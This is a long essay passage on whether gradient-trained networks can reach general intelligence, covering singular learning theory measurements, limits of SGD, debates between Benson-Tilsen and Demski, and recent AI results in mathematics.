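In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated λ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies that Pythia's developers had released from throughout training. The true λ isn't known for models this large, so they compared their estimates with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose past a chosen limit. Models with a higher estimated λ were harder to compress. When they compressed models by storing each parameter with fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

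They had a theoretical reason to expect a connection. One way to send a dataset is to describe a model and then use it to encode the data. They prove that, with a suitable code, this message is about λ log n bits longer than it would be if the receiver already knew the true source of the data, where n is the number of examples. A solution with λ = 50 therefore adds about 730 bits for 25,000 examples, whereas a regular model with 1,000 parameters adds about 7,300. The experiment is a useful independent check that the estimates track complexity in large models, but it can't show that their absolute size is right.

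Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a harder test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first removed parts of Pythia-1B to find out how it matches brackets, and identified 26 of its 144 components, which work in five stages. They then measured the loss landscape around every component at 154 points in training, and checked whether the two methods picked out the same components at the same times.

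The two measures agreed only partly. At the end of training, ranking components by estimated λ gave a correlation of 0.64 with ranking them by the effect of removing them. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, rather than the artificial strings used to find the circuit. Over the course of training, changes in the curvature around a component correlated with changes in its importance, typically at 0.51. But comparing each component's curvature with the importance of the average component gave 0.50, so most of the agreement reflects a trend shared by the whole model. Measurements of this kind can't yet replace the slower work of analyzing a network component by component.

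Ji and colleagues also cite an application to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores other models' answers. Kimi K3 is about 300 times larger, and researchers have not yet tested the theory on anything like a current frontier model. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

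### Programs as points in a landscape

Furman's distinction between a network's function and its "effective program" lacked a precise definition. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, give one for Turing machines, the simple abstract computers used in the theory of computation. They place ordinary programs in a continuous landscape by allowing the machine to misread its own code. Each point in the landscape specifies how probable each misreading is. An ordinary program is a point where the machine never misreads its code, and if the program computes the right function, its loss is as low as possible.

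The shape of the landscape around a program then depends on which misreadings lead to a wrong answer. For each entry i in the code, Murfet and Troiani count how many single errors in that entry change the output on an input x, and call this count gᵢ(x). The curvature of the landscape in the directions i and j is proportional to the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs.

Take a program with two entries and two equally common inputs. If an error in the first entry spoils only the first input and an error in the second spoils only the second input, the averages form the table

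½ 0
0 ½

and the landscape curves in every direction. If both entries matter only for the first input, all four averages are ½. There is then a direction with no curvature, because the two entries affect the output in the same way. Murfet and Troiani argue that typical programs have many such directions, and that their pattern reflects how the program is organised.

Error correction can lower λ. Suppose a program reads one entry three times and takes a majority vote. If each reading fails with a small probability w, the vote fails with a probability of about 3w². The loss grows roughly as the square of the chance of a wrong answer, so with the vote it rises as w⁴ instead of w², and the entry's contribution to λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Voting makes the program longer and adds computation, but the program is simpler by SLT's measure.

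Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different values of λ, and a Bayesian learner can prefer one to the other. This makes Furman's distinction precise, at least for small machines with a fixed set of symbols and states. The program that Murfet and Troiani analyse in most detail only checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They have not shown that the circuits in a trained transformer correspond to singularities in the same way.

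If SLT can favour a longer program, its notion of simplicity differs from Solomonoff's. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) nevertheless proves a connection between them. Solomonoff induction combines the predictions of many programs, some of which imitate a Bayesian learner. One such program divides parameter space into boxes, chooses a box at random, and generates the next piece of data from the parameters at the box's centre. It divides the box into smaller ones as the data accumulate.

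Using boxes instead of exact settings introduces an error, but the program shrinks them fast enough that the error in the logarithm at step t is at most 1/t². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the program's probability for any dataset is always within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's. Since Solomonoff's method includes this program, its total loss on n examples is at most

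nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

which is the free energy formula again. The result is only an upper limit. Some quite different program may predict the same data much better, so a low λ guarantees that Solomonoff's method will do well, but a high λ doesn't show that it will do badly.

### From Bayesian learning to SGD

Nobody trains a large network by Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* states that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. A Bayesian learner considers every parameter setting at once, whereas SGD follows a single path. Hänni's worry that no gradual path may lead to a simple solution applies here too. The missing step from pentagon to hexagon is an example.

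Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) accept in *You Are What You Eat* that SGD may not find the settings that the posterior favours, but they reply that SLT has been a useful guide in experiments. One possible connection between SGD and the posterior is that, at each step, SGD favours the same settings as a posterior with some number of examples, and that this number grows during training. Training would then pass through simple, less accurate solutions before reaching complicated, more accurate ones, as it did in the first two stages of the small language model. Watanabe's theorems don't guarantee this hypothesis about SGD, and the periods in which λ falls suggest that it is at best incomplete.

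### Does the theory describe Bayesian learning in real networks?

Dmitry Vaintrob doubts that SLT would describe a large network even if we did train it by Bayesian learning. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he calls the claim that SLT is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models. Watanabe's theorems hold when the number of parameters is fixed and the number of examples grows without limit. But a real network has an enormous number of parameters, and in the worst case the number of examples needed to guarantee that the formula holds grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

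His second point is that a small imperfection in the network or the data can remove an exact singularity. In the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², the second term represents such an imperfection. It is much larger than the first term when w is close enough to zero, so λ is strictly 1/2. But it matters only when w is smaller than about 0.01, where the loss is around 0.00000002. A learner needs tens of millions of examples to detect a difference that small, and with fewer it behaves as if λ were 1/4. The theorem is correct about the limit, but a researcher with a million examples would get a better prediction by using 1/4 than 1/2.

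A defender of SLT could answer that the estimator measures λ at the scale that matters, and in this example it would give roughly 1/4. Vaintrob agrees that an approximate landscape with exact singularities could sometimes make good predictions, but argues that in at least two cases it doesn't.

One is modular addition, with networks trained on squared error. Other researchers have analysed these networks with mean field theory, a method from physics that describes a very large system by the average effect of its parts. In their account, each neuron's incoming weights are like a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the network gets approximately the right answer because it adds up so many neurons. The main term in the free energy is then an amount per neuron that depends on the whole shape of the distribution. This amount is not a rational number, whereas λ always is. According to Vaintrob,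 experiments confirmed these predictions. If so, the free energy in this case doesn't come from the neighbourhood of any singularity.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) nevertheless studies grokking using λ, defined around the local minimum that training reaches. The two approaches may be compatible, since λ could rank the memorised and general solutions correctly even if it gives the wrong free energy for both.

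Vaintrob's other case is approximating a large table of weights by the product of two smaller ones. How hard this is depends on the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern in it contributes. SLT gives a clean prediction if some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, however, most of them fall gradually, roughly as i^(−0.4) for the i-th value. The 500th is then 0.083 and the 1,000th is 0.063, so no clear gap separates large values from small ones. Vaintrob says the prediction fails completely here and gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. This argument is weaker than the one about modular addition because he has only outlined the mathematics.

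He disputes the interpretation of the experiments, not their value. He and Nina Panickssery found that the estimate of λ tracks the description length of what a modular addition network has learned, and that it distinguishes networks that memorise from those that generalise. He would prefer to call the estimate a heat capacity, the physics term for how much energy a system absorbs as its temperature rises. Engineers can measure a metal's heat capacity without knowing which theory of its atoms is correct, and researchers could likewise use the estimate to detect stages of training whether or not singularities produce them.

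Ji and colleagues' measurements in Pythia-1B independently support this view. They found that the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions and takes the sampler outside the immediate neighbourhood that the definition of λ requires. When they kept the disturbances small enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, and the next correction was typically 0.03% of it. If a definite number of directions were constrained and the rest were free, the estimate should eventually stop changing as the measurement becomes more sensitive. Instead, it grew about sixteenfold when they made the measurement a hundred times more sensitive, because the curvatures, like Vaintrob's singular values, had no gap between large and small.

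## Could gradient descent fail to find the workings of a general mind?

SGD can fail to find a solution that a network can represent, as it did when it never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Similarly, a network might be able to represent the workings of a general mind, but training might never find them, or might need more steps than anyone could run.

The least doubtful part is that a network could represent a general mind. If a reasonably small circuit can do what a mind does, so can a reasonably small network. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject that premise in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because intelligence comes from complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. But a general mind doesn't have to be an accurate model of a human brain. People can't predict their own brains in detail,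 and they still act sensibly in an unpredictable world. Landgrebe and Smith therefore also need to explain why an evolved system can do this but a built one can't.

### What SGD can learn from the right starting point

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that for any efficient method of learning from examples, there is a network of manageable size that SGD can train to almost the same accuracy. A method is efficient if the examples and computing time it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

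The main drawback is that the starting network must be specially designed. Developers normally start from random parameters, but Abbe and Sandon set the parameters so that the SGD updates carry out another learning algorithm, with some parameters serving as its memory. The designer doesn't need to know which algorithm suits the task. For any fixed limit on examples and time, a single starting network can learn whatever is learnable within that limit. But the limit may be impractically high. With inputs of 1,000 bits, a method whose running time grows as the tenth power of the input size takes 10³⁰ steps and still counts as efficient.

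The theorem also depends on SGD using one example per step, because averaging over examples destroys details that single examples keep. Suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of switches in some secret group are on, and the group could be any subset of 100 switches. You can find the group with ordinary algebra from a little over 100 examples. But any two different groups give the same answer on exactly half of all switch settings, so a guess that is wrong about one switch scores no better than one that is wrong about fifty. The average slope over all examples therefore contains almost no information about which way to adjust the network. Abbe and Sandon proved that, with a tiny amount of noise, training on such averages fails from every starting network unless the number of steps is exponential in the number of switches.

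Large-scale training averages over big batches, so it resembles the case where SGD fails more than the one where it succeeds. Nobody would train a network in Abbe and Sandon's way to get a useful system, but their result shows that a proof that SGD is weak needs specific assumptions about the starting network, the batches or the data.

### Data that show the steps

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) gets a similar guarantee by changing the data instead of the starting network. For any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate that function. The dataset has to show the intermediate steps of the computation. A linear predictor only adds up weighted inputs and picks the token with the highest score.

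For example, take two bits and ask whether exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum with a cut-off gets all four cases right. A predictor that may write down an extra token first can do it in two steps:

1. Write c = 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, and c = 0 otherwise.
2. Write 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

If both bits are 1, c is 1 and the second sum is 0, which gives the right answer. Each step is easy to learn because the training text includes the correct value of c. *Position* (2025) derives the same theorem from compositional sparsity, its name for the property that each piece depends on only a few inputs. Furman's account of programs relies on the same property.

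Malach tested the idea on multiplying two four-digit numbers. A 775-million-parameter network without a transformer's attention mechanism got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, the same share as a 7-billion-parameter transformer trained for arithmetic. It needed 100 million training sequences that showed the intermediate steps. Leaving out steps shortens the sequences but makes learning harder. In the light problem, if each step combines k switches, n switches take about n/k steps, but the difficulty of learning each step grows exponentially with k.

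Nobody can write out the workings of a mind the way anyone can write out long multiplication. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen points out that mathematicians rarely record their false starts and discarded ideas, and mostly couldn't if they tried, so the text that models learn from contains results without most of the thinking that led to them. Malach's theorem provides no guarantee for such data.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards avoids part of this problem, because the model produces the intermediate steps itself. But the model learns nothing from a question it never answers correctly, so it can learn a long chain of reasoning only if it sometimes completes one by luck or has already learned most of the parts on easier questions.

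### Why some functions take so much longer

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures how much an ordinary network has to get right at once. The networks start from random parameters and receive d inputs, each randomly +1 or −1. The correct output depends on only a few of the inputs, and the network has to learn which.

Suppose the output is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The output averages 1 when x₁ is +1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, so the network can detect x₁ without using the other inputs. The second input has no such effect alone. But once the network uses x₁, it can detect x₂, because when x₁ is +1 the output averages 2 if x₂ is +1 and 0 if x₂ is −1. It can then find x₃ in the same way.

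Suppose instead that the output is x₁x₂x₃ alone. Knowing x₁, or even both x₁ and x₂, doesn't help predict the output, because the unknown x₃ is equally likely to keep the product's sign or reverse it. The network has to find all three inputs together, which makes this function much harder to learn than the first one, even though it is shorter.

The "leap" of a function expresses the difference as a number. Write the function as a sum of products, arrange the products in the most favourable order, and count how many new inputs each one adds. The largest of these counts is the leap, L. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if L is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives the following figures for 1,000 inputs:

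| Function | Leap | SGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁶ |
| the product of ten inputs | 10 | 10²⁷ |
| the same, plus the product of the first five | 5 | 10¹² |

The last two rows show how much a halfway stage helps. In a simulation with 100 inputs, the error stayed almost level for long periods and dropped each time the network found the next group. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture only for two-layer networks with a modified form of SGD. Their conjecture excludes networks built to imitate other algorithms, so it doesn't conflict with the universality theorem.

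Real data may be easier to learn from, because neighbouring words or pixels are strongly related, whereas the inputs here are independent. If x₂ and x₃ agreed 90% of the time, x₁x₂x₃ would equal x₁ 90% of the time, and the network could start by learning x₁. Nobody can compute the leap of "general intelligence", but the result suggests that gradient descent could fail to find a capacity that helps only when ten parts are in place, yet could find a more complicated one easily if each part lowers the loss when it is added.

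### Hänni's two craters

In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, Hänni argues that, in general, the structures found in practice are overwhelmingly those that training can build by a series of small changes, each useful by itself. Other structures may be just as simple and still almost never appear.

He imagines a loss landscape with two craters that look the same near the bottom. One is isolated, and a long valley leads down into the other. If the landscape is a square and each crater is a hundredth as wide, a random starting point has about one chance in 10,000 of lying in the isolated crater. A valley of the same width that runs across the whole square contains about one starting point in 100. The valley's advantage grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The learning coefficient describes the landscape close to a solution, so it would be the same for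 both craters and couldn't predict which one training finds.

Repeated training runs usually end with similar losses, and Hänni argues that this could happen even if training doesn't find something close to the best solution. Suppose there are 10,000 useful patterns and each run learns any given one with a probability of one half. Nearly every run would then learn between 4,850 and 5,150 of them, and the losses would be almost equal, although any two runs would share only about half of what they had learned. Hänni also cites experiments in which researchers cut a trained network down to a small part that works well, then retrain that part from new random parameters. As he recalls the results, the loss ends up much worse, so training missed a better solution.

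Hänni says he is about 95% confident in claims like these, but only within a way of thinking about "structures" that he expects researchers to replace. He also says the work on leaps is only roughly the kind of example he wants.

Simon Pepin Lehalleur, who works on applying singular learning theory to training, replied that Hänni's view is mostly compatible with that programme. He says no one claims that SGD on realistic networks behaves like Watanabe's Bayesian learner. He agrees that structures develop step by step, and he expects the geometry of the loss to control the steps. This includes the geometry of the "effective losses" for individual circuits while the rest of the network is in place. He expects the learning coefficient to be the most important measurement of this geometry but not the only one. He argues that some such measurements must exist because training would be far more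 chaotic if only the loss mattered.

Making this reply means conceding the main point about the craters, that the shape of the final solution is not enough to predict whether training gets there. The remaining dispute is whether researchers can find measurements that predict the next step. Experiments so far have mostly detected stages as they happened, which is easier than predicting them.

### The same picture from different workings

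Training might also find a solution that behaves correctly but is badly organised inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that this is common. They call it a "fractured entangled representation", in which a network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms and mixes up concepts that should be independent. They compare it to a program full of copied and pasted code.

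Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from 15 images at a time. Each picture comes from a small network that takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, and a program varied the networks between generations. The researchers trained a second network to produce the same skull, using the evolved network's layout rearranged into regular layers, with new random parameters. SGD reproduced the picture almost perfectly. SGD failed on the original, irregular layout, even though that layout had already produced the skull.

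The two successful networks differ greatly inside. In the evolved one, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the SGD network, the two halves don't match until the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture. The difference remained when Kumar and colleagues tried other coordinates, which can reveal hidden order, as happened with networks that multiply. It also remained when they changed many weights together in random directions.

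The evolved network's history probably explains its order. Its ancestors became symmetric first, then looked like a face, and later like a skull, so the later features built on the earlier ones. SGD may not have caused the other network's disorder. Aiming directly at one target may matter more than the method used to reach it. When Woolley and Stanley gave the same kind of evolutionary program a Picbreeder image as a fixed target in an earlier study, it also produced needlessly large networks.

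Training a network on a single picture does little to make it learn that skulls are symmetric, so the experiment is weak evidence about models trained on trillions of tokens. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify the separate mechanisms. In their examples from language models, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, while the later GPT-4 managed both. We can't tell from the answers alone whether GPT-4 had one procedure for counting or just more separate ones than GPT-3. In the modular addition network, SGD with weight decay did replace a memorised table with a single method.

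Two papers from November 2026 continue this work. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a second training loss to steer networks towards the tidier kind of solution. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests that training seldom finds such solutions unaided because they are rare among all the solutions to a problem. If a network that reuses its parts counts as simple, this is hard to reconcile with Bushnaq's idea that simple solutions take up more room. One way to test this would be to compare the learning coefficients of the two skull networks.

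The answer affects whether a trained network could belong with animals in Buckner's category, because a network with a separate mechanism for each ability could pass every test and still not belong.

### A proof that learning a mind is intractable

The strongest negative claim comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, who say they have proved that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by learning from data. The argument runs as follows:

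1. Human behaviour results from some computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists.
2. An engineer has perfect samples of situations and human responses to them, and may use any learning method to look for a program below a certain size.
3. The engineer succeeds if there is a reasonable chance that the program picks human-like responses slightly more often than random guessing would.
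4. If an efficient method could do this, it could also solve a certain puzzle. In the puzzle, a source supplies pairs of inputs and outputs, and either a short program predicts every output or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. To find out which, run the method on some pairs and test its program on new ones.
5. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, so no such method exists.

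Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations. The conclusion looks very secure because they reach it even while assuming that the engineer has better data than real data, which are noisy and incomplete.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the fourth step. The engineer's method has to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's pairs can come from any source that a computer can efficiently sample. A method could therefore do well on human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce ungrammatical strings of words.

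Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would prove too much. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs" and conclude that image recognition is unlearnable. We could even conclude that no network can learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey, a trivial task.

A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn, even for methods whose built-in biases suit it. Encryption done by hand might be hard to learn from the outputs alone, because they look random to anyone without the key. But it might become easy if the data included people's pen-and-paper working, as in Malach's theorem.

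Guerzhoy is right, and *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) also treats the proof as flawed. That leaves the much older result that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and outputs alone. The third step also sets such a low bar that language models seem to clear it, since they predict the next token of a text far better than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that success at one size doesn't refute their theorem, which concerns how the computation required grows as situations become more complex, but Guerzhoy's objection applies at every size.

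A similar worst-case argument would apply to brains. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* notes that choosing a rational action for any possible situation is intractable in some cases. People still act sensibly most of the time, presumably because the situations they meet are not the worst ones. Guerzhoy has shown only that this proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

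### What brains and evolution suggest

Brains are networks too, and evolution made large ones by modifying smaller ones. If human generality came mainly from that growth, enlarging artificial networks might be enough to make them general. In his debate with Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski compares a language model to a parrot trained on the whole internet, which might do well on textbook examples but generalise poorly only because its brain is small. In support, he notes that larger models usually learn more from the same data.

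But a parrot's brain already has learning mechanisms that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Enlarging it would show what size adds to a good learning algorithm. Applying the comparison to language models assumes that their algorithm is already good enough, which is the point in dispute.

Benson-Tilsen draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Evolution varied the learning algorithm itself and selected variants by how well the resulting animals managed over their whole lives. SGD adjusts parameters within a design that people chose, and in pretraining it adjusts them to improve next-token prediction. He argues that having room for the right circuit somewhere in a huge network doesn't help unless training can reach it. Hänni's craters and the failed skull both support this.

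His contrast is too sharp in one respect, because SGD can also produce learning algorithms. The small transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input acquired a simple learning procedure that no one wrote. Developers also search over algorithms when they change their training methods. Demski expects them to keep fixing one weakness after another, since they can try again when an attempt at a more capable system fails. Benson-Tilsen replies that most researchers never have an idea of the kind that is missing. The rapid gains since 2025 favour Demski's view for tasks with checkable answers, but we can't infer from them how many ideas are still missing for other tasks.

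Evolution also gave each brain a starting point, so a newborn's brain is not a random network. Abbe and Sandon's theorem shows how much a carefully chosen starting network can add to a simple learning rule. Whatever evolution put there has to fit in the genome, which in humans holds about 750 megabytes, far less than the parameters of a large language model. Even if that means there isn't much left to discover, a short answer can be very hard to find, as with the secret group of switches, which takes only 100 bits to write down.

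## Can trained systems form ideas that their training data did not contain?

If present training methods lack ideas that evolution found, trained systems should be weak at something people do well. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks these systems are weak at forming ideas. In his 2025 debate with Abram Demski, he distinguished between originating an idea, by working it out, and copying it from someone who already has it.

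Someone can originate an idea that others have already had. Benson-Tilsen says that children largely work out for themselves what a chair is, and later attach the word "chair" to that concept. A language model learns about chairs from sentences written by people who have the concept. He holds that when we ask whether a system is generally intelligent, we are really asking whether it can originate ideas.

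On this view, a long list of tasks a model can do is weak evidence. An impressive result may mean that the model is more intelligent than we expected, or that the task needs less intelligence than we thought. Benson-Tilsen complains that people usually draw only the first conclusion.

Demski agreed that the models of the time did badly on anything new. They could explain textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any flaw he could find, but they made basic mistakes when he asked a slightly unusual question. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, they usually gave a plausible argument that assumed what it was meant to prove. He still saw about a 60% chance that AI would surpass people at almost everything by 2030. Benson-Tilsen saw less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' existing research would produce such AI by then.

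### How far can recombination go?

Benson-Tilsen objected that models improve by distilling what people have written, so progress could stop near the human level. Demski accepted this for text prediction, but thought that each later training method had raised the level models could reach. A model that reasons step by step can also combine facts that nobody has combined before. Someone at a live version of the debate called the limit of this process the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know. For example, if one research group finds that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another finds that the enzyme worsens a disease, a model trained on both groups' papers can infer that the drug might help, even if no person has read both.

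Demski added an "inductive closure", which also includes whatever one can infer from patterns in examples. He cited Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unspecified function f. After training on examples such as f(2) = 5, f(3) = 7 and f(10) = 21, a model might write code that doubles a number and adds one. The models could sometimes do this even though no training example contained the code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models had only attached a new name to concepts they already had. Demski thought such replies risked treating whatever AI had not yet done as the essence of creativity.

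Benson-Tilsen's reply fits that example, because doubling and adding occur everywhere in the training data. The reply is harder to apply to mathematics. Every provable theorem follows from axioms that are already written down, but finding the proof may still require a new concept. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the example of subtracting three from two, which makes no sense until somebody has developed negative numbers.

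Demski thought that models trained on harder and harder theorems would eventually have to invent abstractions as they reasoned. But Benson-Tilsen predicted that in the next few years the models probably wouldn't independently come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own.

### Learning from less data

People learn to speak and reason from far less text than a language model needs. Demski once took this as a sign that transformers can't represent human concepts and must memorise many cases where a person uses one generalisation. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train language models on about as much text as a person learns from. They matched GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by adjusting the network's design and going through the data repeatedly.

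Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 was far behind the models of 2025. Demski answered that his old view had ruled out reaching even GPT-2's level, and that the entrants had small budgets. BabyLM is good evidence against a strict limit on what transformers can learn from a human-sized amount of data, but weak evidence that the same tricks would work for a much more capable model.

Benson-Tilsen set a harder standard, predicting that for the next few years, no model would match the best models of 2025 after training on only ten times as much text as a well-read person has read by the age of 40. Someone who reads two 100,000-word books a week from age 5 to 40 gets through about 3,600 books. Ten times that is 3.6 billion words, or roughly 5 billion tokens. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on about 3,000 times as many tokens. Benson-Tilsen regards a model's need for data as one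 more sign that the model may lack the algorithms people use to form ideas, but not as strong evidence that general intelligence is far away.

### If every repair uncovers another flaw

Another participant, Mateusz, borrowed an argument from AI safety debates, where pessimists often say that solving each known danger isn't enough because one that nobody has thought of will follow. Similarly, he argued, Benson-Tilsen could keep naming weaknesses in language models and Demski could keep suggesting repairs, but after enough rounds Demski should expect weaknesses that nobody has named. To be confident of superintelligence soon, Demski would need a general understanding of intelligence rather than a collection of repairs.

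Demski answered that a single missed danger could be fatal, but developers can try again after a model fails. Demski added that if models become good enough at AI research, they can help fix the remaining flaws.

Benson-Tilsen replied that systems repaired in this way would do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative, and that finding the missing ideas requires creativity. He compared Demski's forecast to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles became far more powerful only because people invented other ways to propel them.

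### Imitating someone who is learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that training a system to imitate a learner does not produce a system that keeps learning. Suppose a student spends a year studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics and fills several notebooks. The student's brain changes throughout the year, so the last notebook uses concepts the student didn't have when starting the first. A network trained to predict the notebooks can pick up those concepts, but its parameters stop changing when training ends. To write the next year's notebooks, it would have to reproduce the effect of another year's learning on the student's brain, using only the text in its input.

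A model can still learn some things after its parameters are fixed. Hoogland and colleagues trained a small transformer that could infer a new linear rule from examples in its input. Demski accepts that models learn much less this way than in training, but he expects the gap to narrow as they handle longer inputs and do more conceptual work in their written reasoning. Benson-Tilsen thinks even continual training wouldn't be enough with present designs, because he expects that such a model would still be slow to create concepts and to rework old ones for new situations.

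ARC-AGI-3 tests a modest version of this ability by giving systems unfamiliar games without instructions. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted set-up for the previous version of Astra preserved the model's reasoning between requests, so access to earlier reasoning may account for much of the gap between the two scores.

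Working out the rules of such a game is a small example of forming a new idea. The result also shows how much a model can learn by keeping notes instead of changing its parameters. Byrnes's argument is stronger for skills that take months to acquire and are hard to write down, which these games don't test.

### Old tools and new combinations in mathematics

AI's mathematical discoveries in 2025 were easy to dismiss. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to vary computer programs and keeps the ones that score best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems by May 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on another 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, noted that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. Benson-Tilsen expected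 such gains wherever a problem allows a lot of algebraic trial and error, and thought they revealed little about general intelligence.

The unit distance problem was a better test. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. On a grid of whole-number points, each point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and the signs and order can vary. Erdős built his best arrangements from grids, choosing distances that can be formed in many such ways. Mathematicians came to believe that no arrangement could do much better, and so the count could grow only slightly faster than n.

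In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. For arrangements of the new kind, the count grows at least as fast as n^(1+ε), for some fixed ε above zero. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, gives an early value for ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, the extra factor n^ε reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then improved the argument and raised ε to 0.014, which lowers the necessary n to about 2 × 10²¹.

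People chose the problem and checked the answer, but the model found the proof without their help. Erdős's grids correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of increasingly complicated number systems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace the proof's crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh and by Golod and Shafarevich.

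Several experts whom OpenAI consulted said that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, told Scientific American that AI can work "for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians" without being overwhelmed. He is describing an advantage in persistence more than in forming concepts. But other mathematicians were able to build on the result. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Sawin, Thomas Bloom and their colleagues used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

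The Jacobian conjecture was also false. The conjecture was that a map made of polynomials can always be undone by another such map if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is constant and not zero. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. Mathematicians had tried to settle the conjecture for 87 years when Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions in July 2026.

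Accounts of the human role differ. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) credits the counterexample to Fable and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, but Alberto (2026), who writes about AI, says Fable worked alone. METR also warns that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that people put into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

Alberto reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found the example by brute force. Tao then had a long exchange with another model, GPT-5.6, to work out why the example succeeds. An example can be ingenious without containing a new concept. If this discovery leads to a new concept, it may come from the later explanation, which people and models are both working on.

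In October an internal Anthropic model overturned two assumptions in theoretical computer science. The first concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps, and researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network, which took about n³ steps.

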